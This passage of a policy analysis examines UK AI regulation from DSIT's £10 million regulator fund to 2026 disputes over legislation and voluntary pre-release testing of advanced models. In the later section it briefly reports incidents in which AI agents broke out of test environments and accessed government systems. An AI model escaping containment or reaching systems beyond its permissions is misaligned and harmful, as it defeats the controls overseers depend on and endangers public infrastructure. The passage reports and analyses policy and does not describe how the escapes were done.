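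Over two years, £714,000 would pay for three or four specialists, assuming each costs £100,000 a year including overheads. That would be a useful start for a regulator with no AI experts, but it would make little difference to one that has to investigate large technology companies. The committee's conclusion is therefore sounder than the calculation it used.

Donelan had faced the same objection on the day of the announcement, when she gave evidence to the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Baroness Harding asked whether the agencies that deal with harms such as disinformation and terrorism had received bigger budgets because of AI. Donelan described the support for regulators, and Harding replied that this "sounded like no, they do not have more money". Donelan answered that they had the £10 million, that many had also had recent budget settlements, and that each department made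 its own decisions about its regulators. She said the government could provide more money if its review of gaps showed a need for it.

Her point about budgets is fair, because regulators could spend other money on AI besides the £10 million. But she did not say how much of those settlements was for AI, and regulators have to cover all their other duties from the same budgets.

### What can small grants to regulators achieve?

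The Regulators' Pioneer Fund is the closest comparison. Its third round opened in July 2022 and allowed regulators and local authorities to apply for up to £1 million each, for projects lasting 8 to 18 months. The round received 44 applications, according to the UK government's *Projects selected for the Regulators' Pioneer Fund (2022)*. The fourth round runs until September 2026.

Grants from earlier rounds mostly paid for trials, research and draft rules. Milton Keynes City Council tested drone deliveries of urgent medical supplies. Coventry City Council and its partners wrote a framework for local authorities' use of drones. The MHRA studied the transparency and explainability of AI in medical devices. That study is close to what DSIT wanted from the £10 million and relates directly to one of the five principles.

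The food grant gives a better idea of what a regulator can do with more money and a narrower task. The Food Standards Agency now advises companies individually before and after they apply. According to the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO), applications for cell-grown products have nearly doubled, and seven companies that make food by precision fermentation moved to the next stage of approval within six months. The RIO expects approval times for these foods to halve, but it provided the money, and the agency does not expect to finish its first two safety assessments of cell-grown products until February 2027.

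These examples suggest that a small grant can help complete a specific project, especially if the regulator already knows what it wants to do. They give less reason to expect that it can build permanent expertise. Winners of the Pioneer Fund's fourth round had to commit to maintaining their projects' benefits after the grant ends, so any continuing costs will fall on their ordinary budgets. Projects under the AI Capability Fund had only about half a year, which is enough time to build a prototype but hardly enough to recruit and train a team.

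### Should the AI industry pay?

The Commons committee wanted the next government to agree further funding with the regulators and to consider a "one-off or recurring industry levy", Tech Monitor reported. The levy could add to or replace taxpayers' money for the regulators' work on AI.

Turnover is a more sensible measure because it gives some idea of what companies can afford. On the committee's figures, a 0.12% charge on Microsoft's UK turnover would have raised the full £10 million. There is a precedent in finance, where the Financial Conduct Authority funds its work with fees from the firms it regulates.

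The arrangement would be harder to copy for AI. A bank that uses AI already pays the Financial Conduct Authority, and might have to pay again if the levy covered users as well as developers. If the levy covered only developers, a few large companies would pay for the supervision of schools, hospitals and employers that use their products in ways the developers do not control. Someone would also have to divide the proceeds among regulators with very different needs. A compulsory levy would normally require legislation, which DSIT was trying to avoid when it offered the £10 million.

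The Labour government replied to the committee in January 2025. It promised to support regulators as they developed guidance for their sectors, including through the RIO, according to the Society for Computers and Law's summary, *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). A year later, DSIT's progress report listed only the two grant schemes as funding for regulators, with no levy.

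## Could funding and guidance take the place of new law?

DSIT offered the £10 million as part of an alternative to legislation. It argued in its consultation response that the risk from an AI system depends mostly on where people use it, so the regulators who already know each sector are best placed to deal with it. In its view, those regulators mainly lack skill and coordination, which a ministry can supply without an Act of Parliament. DSIT also argued that nobody yet understands the risks well enough to write good rules, and that a law passed in a hurry would soon be out of date. It concluded that the government should pay for skills first and legislate later if that isn't enough.

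DSIT had at least one measure for each step.

| Step in the argument | Measures in February 2024 |
|---|---|
| Existing regulators know their sectors | DSIT left them to apply the five principles, and asked fourteen bodies for AI plans |
| Some of them lack skills | The £10 million |
| They need to act consistently | Guidance on the principles, the central function and a steering committee |
| Their powers may have gaps | A review of powers and remits, and a register of AI risks across the economy |
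| Law can wait | DSIT kept a duty on regulators, and rules for the most advanced AI, under review |

### Does knowing a sector lead a regulator to act?

The claim about sector knowledge is the most convincing. A program that reads X-rays and one that sets insurance prices can fail in very different ways, and the regulators for medicine and finance already know their fields. Donelan told the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee in December 2023 that a separate AI regulator would duplicate their work and take a long time to set up. Over half of respondents to the consultation agreed that the five principles would cover the main risks if regulators applied them well.

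The AI plans were supposed to show whether regulators were following the white paper. DSIT encouraged each regulator to describe what it was doing in line with the paper, the AI risks in its sector, how its skills compared with what it needed, and its plans for the next twelve months. DSIT would then use the answers to help decide whether regulators needed a legal duty. It was therefore relying mainly on regulators' accounts of their own performance, and a regulator has more reason to tell a ministry that it needs money than to report that it has been slow.

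Finance is a good test of the approach because its regulators are large and experienced. In its plan, the Financial Conduct Authority matched the five principles to rules it already enforced. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the authority, the Bank of England and the Treasury for a "wait-and-see" approach to AI that exposed consumers and the financial system to potentially serious harm. The MPs wanted the authority to publish guidance by the end of 2026 on how consumer protection rules apply to AI. They also wanted stress tests of how firms would cope with a market shock caused by AI.

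Neither of those requires a new Act. The committee's findings therefore support DSIT's belief that existing law can achieve a lot, but they count against the assumption that capable regulators will make full use of it unprompted. New powers may also go unused. Parliament had already given the Treasury the power to bring technology suppliers that the financial system depends on under the regulators' supervision, but the Treasury had not yet designated any when the committee reported.

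### What money cannot do

A grant can pay for an engineer at a regulator, but only legislation can give the regulator the power to demand a company's test results. When DSIT asked about a legal duty, around a third of respondents argued that the approach would need further, targeted legislation. Many of them wanted to expand regulators' powers, particularly their powers to investigate. Some respondents wanted a general AI law or a new AI regulator.

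A grant also does nothing about a risk that no regulator covers, because no regulator would receive the money. The Commons committee had recommended a "gap analysis" of regulators' powers, and in December 2023 Donelan admitted that DSIT had not done one "as formally" as the MPs had in mind. Sarah Munby, DSIT's most senior official, defended the informal approach, saying that the department was reviewing all the regulators systematically and that some had decided, as their skills grew, that they did not need powers they had once thought necessary. The laws they enforce mostly set outcomes, such as treating people fairly. Companies need guidance on how to achieve those outcomes with AI, and the regulator can write it without a new power.

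Munby's argument works well for data protection, the example she gave. But outsiders could not check whether it held for other regulators, because she would not commit to publishing the findings. In February 2024 DSIT promised to review the gaps "on an ongoing basis", but set no date for any results in its list of next steps.

DSIT itself described a problem that neither skills nor guidance would solve. In its hypothetical example, an accountancy firm buys software to shortlist job applicants, and the software rejects a clearly suitable candidate. An investigation finds that the software discriminates because its maker built it on a general-purpose model that a foreign company had trained on biased employment records. Equality law would normally hold the accountancy firm responsible and, in limited circumstances, the software's maker. Holding the foreign developer responsible would be difficult,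 although the bias began there. With more money, the Equality and Human Rights Commission could find more such cases, but it would still be pursuing the accountancy firm, which knew least about the fault.

### Why not a one-clause bill?

The smallest legal step the government could have taken was to require regulators to "have due regard" to the five principles. Regulators would have had to consider the principles seriously when making decisions, and a court could have checked that they did, but they could still have decided that something else mattered more. The duty would not have given regulators new powers or imposed any requirements on AI companies.

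The government had said in the white paper that it expected to introduce this duty when parliamentary time allowed. Most respondents agreed, somewhat or strongly, that the duty would clarify and strengthen regulators' mandates. Nearly a quarter added that regulators would need more resources to carry it out, so they saw funding as necessary for the law to work rather than as a substitute for it. Others warned that a rushed duty could disrupt regulation and innovation, and wanted the government to try the principles without a duty first.

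On 13 December 2023, Greg Clark, who chaired the Commons committee, asked Donelan how a one-clause bill requiring regulators to have due regard to the government's own principles would stifle innovation. Donelan answered that regulators "have to adhere to legislation anyway", and that the white paper had set out to make their work more consistent. When Clark asked again what the problem would be, she accepted that the government would "eventually" have to get to that point, but said it would be "very peculiar" to pass a bill on just that aspect of AI.

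This argument supports a larger bill later, but does not explain how the small one would do harm. Her more general argument against legislating was that a law takes about a year to pass, the next AI models were due within six months, and no country fully understood the risks. These are good reasons not to write detailed technical rules, but much weaker reasons to reject a duty to consider principles as broad as safety and fairness, which DSIT had already chosen and was asking regulators to apply.

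A better objection to the duty would have been that a regulator without AI specialists might meet it only on paper, by adding a paragraph about the principles to each decision, while lawyers for the companies it regulates searched those paragraphs for mistakes. That would be a reason to build up skills before imposing the duty. But this approach only works if regulators gain those skills, and few of the fourteen bodies can be shown to have received money for that purpose. Without a duty, a regulator short of staff can also set the principles aside whenever its existing legal obligations take up its time.

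### What did the supporters support?

The UK government's press release included praise from companies and research groups. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind welcomed the balance between innovation and safety, and especially the extra resources for regulators. Julian David, who headed the trade body techUK, thought the plan could give businesses the clarity they needed. Markus Anderljung of the Centre for the Governance of AI said the UK's approach was "evolving in a positive direction".

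The government chose these remarks, so they are poor evidence of opinion in general, and Google DeepMind is one of the companies that a law on advanced AI would apply to. David's praise came with the conditions that DSIT deliver the money quickly and identify the gaps in regulation. Two of the independent experts in the press release praised the part of the policy that pointed towards law. Anderljung was especially pleased that DSIT had acknowledged a gap in regulating how companies develop and release the most powerful systems. Tommy Shaffer Shane of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, welcomed the "firm recognition that new legislation will be needed" for such systems.

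In its May 2024 report, the Commons committee called on the next government to be ready to legislate if the existing approach fell short.

### The exception for the most advanced models

Anderljung and Shaffer Shane were referring to an exception that DSIT made to its own argument. DSIT conceded that knowledge of a sector might not be enough for "highly capable general-purpose AI", meaning models that can do a wide variety of tasks at least as well as the most advanced models of the day. A fault in one of these models can cause harm in hospitals and in recruitment at the same time, and no single regulator is responsible for the model itself. The organisations that use it may be unable to find the fault.

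DSIT therefore set out a case for binding rules on the few companies that develop such models. It suggested choosing which models to cover based on both the computing power used to train them and tests of what they can do in risky areas. The companies might have to disclose information about their training data, manage risks in set ways or meet corporate governance standards. DSIT wrote that every country would "ultimately" need some kind of legislation.

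It also set demanding conditions for legislating. The government would have to find that existing safeguards were no longer adequate, that companies could not be relied on to carry out voluntary measures, and that existing legal powers could not deal with the risk. It would also have to identify rules that reduced the risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation or competition. Each condition is reasonable, but together they made it easy to postpone a law, because doubt about any one of them was enough to justify delay. In the meantime the AI Safety Institute, which DSIT stressed was not a regulator, would test models with the companies' consent.

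### What happened to the promised bill?

DSIT had planned to publish an update on these rules by the end of 2024, but the government changed in July. In January 2025 the new Labour government promised a bill on the most powerful models. A year later it had not introduced one. In a House of Lords debate that month, according to Westminster Brief, a peer said the government had "stalled" and left companies preparing for "potentially heavy-handed measures" that might never come. Some respondents to the 2023 consultation had also complained that the policy's direction was uncertain. Their complaints weaken the claim that waiting is good for innovation, because a company may put off an investment when it cannot tell what the law will require.

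In the same month, a parliamentarian asked what ethical safeguards the government planned for AI. Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister at DSIT, pointed to existing rules on data protection, competition, equality and online safety, and repeated the promise to boost regulators' capabilities. His answer was much the same as Donelan's position two years earlier.

The government's tone changed in the autumn, after a series of incidents in which AI agents broke out of test environments and accessed government systems. In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech on 12 October, Narayan (2026), the minister for AI with a seat at the cabinet table, said: "We will legislate wherever necessary." He also said that the government would not "look to law alone", citing Britain's first factory inspectors, who were appointed in 1833 because earlier laws to protect children had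 achieved little without anyone to enforce them. This is a good argument for paying for expertise, but the inspectors had laws to enforce, and there were no equivalent laws for the developers of advanced AI.

The government's first step was to add to a bill already in the House of Lords. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a written statement made the same day, Narayan (2026) said ministers were considering how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which covers essential services such as energy and drinking water, could deal with AI. One idea was a way to identify and report near misses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that on 19 October the government tabled an amendment to help it find out how AI cyber security incidents occur, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow.

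Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, interpreted a new clause in the bill as giving the government wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. If she is right, the clause would go a long way towards making the testing of advanced models compulsory. Ministers had presented their plans for the bill more narrowly, as protection against cyber attacks and loss of control rather than as the general rules for developers that DSIT had outlined in 2024.

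A month later, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) still found that the UK had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The MPs listed ten gaps, including the lack of legal powers to access models, require companies to report incidents and stop a release. The institute depended on voluntary cooperation, and the MPs pointed out that this does not guarantee the institute access before release, or any action when its assessment of a model differs from the company's. They recommended giving developers a legal duty to prevent harm.

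Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, rejected calls for a new law on 6 December 2026. He said it was "not as easy" as passing a law to make the risks go away (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He did not want independent testing before release to become a legal duty, and said no single country could pass such a law. His main worry was that Britain might lose access to the most advanced models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*). Officials also feared that the institute could lose its early access to American systems if a new regulator were created.

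The worry is serious. American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and Narayan had told Parliament in October that the government had spent weeks working with developers and the US government to "retain access" for the institute. But the same episode shows how insecure voluntary testing is. Reynolds's reasoning also differs from DSIT's. In 2024 the government wanted to wait until it understood the risks, and research and testing could eventually provide that understanding. The fear of losing access gives it a reason to wait for as long as the leading developers are abroad, however well it understands the risks.

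Constantin notes that Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, maintains that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Byrne is right that it has the legal power, but whether using it would make people safer depends on how much developers value their British customers, because a company that withdrew its models to avoid the law would leave the institute with less to test.
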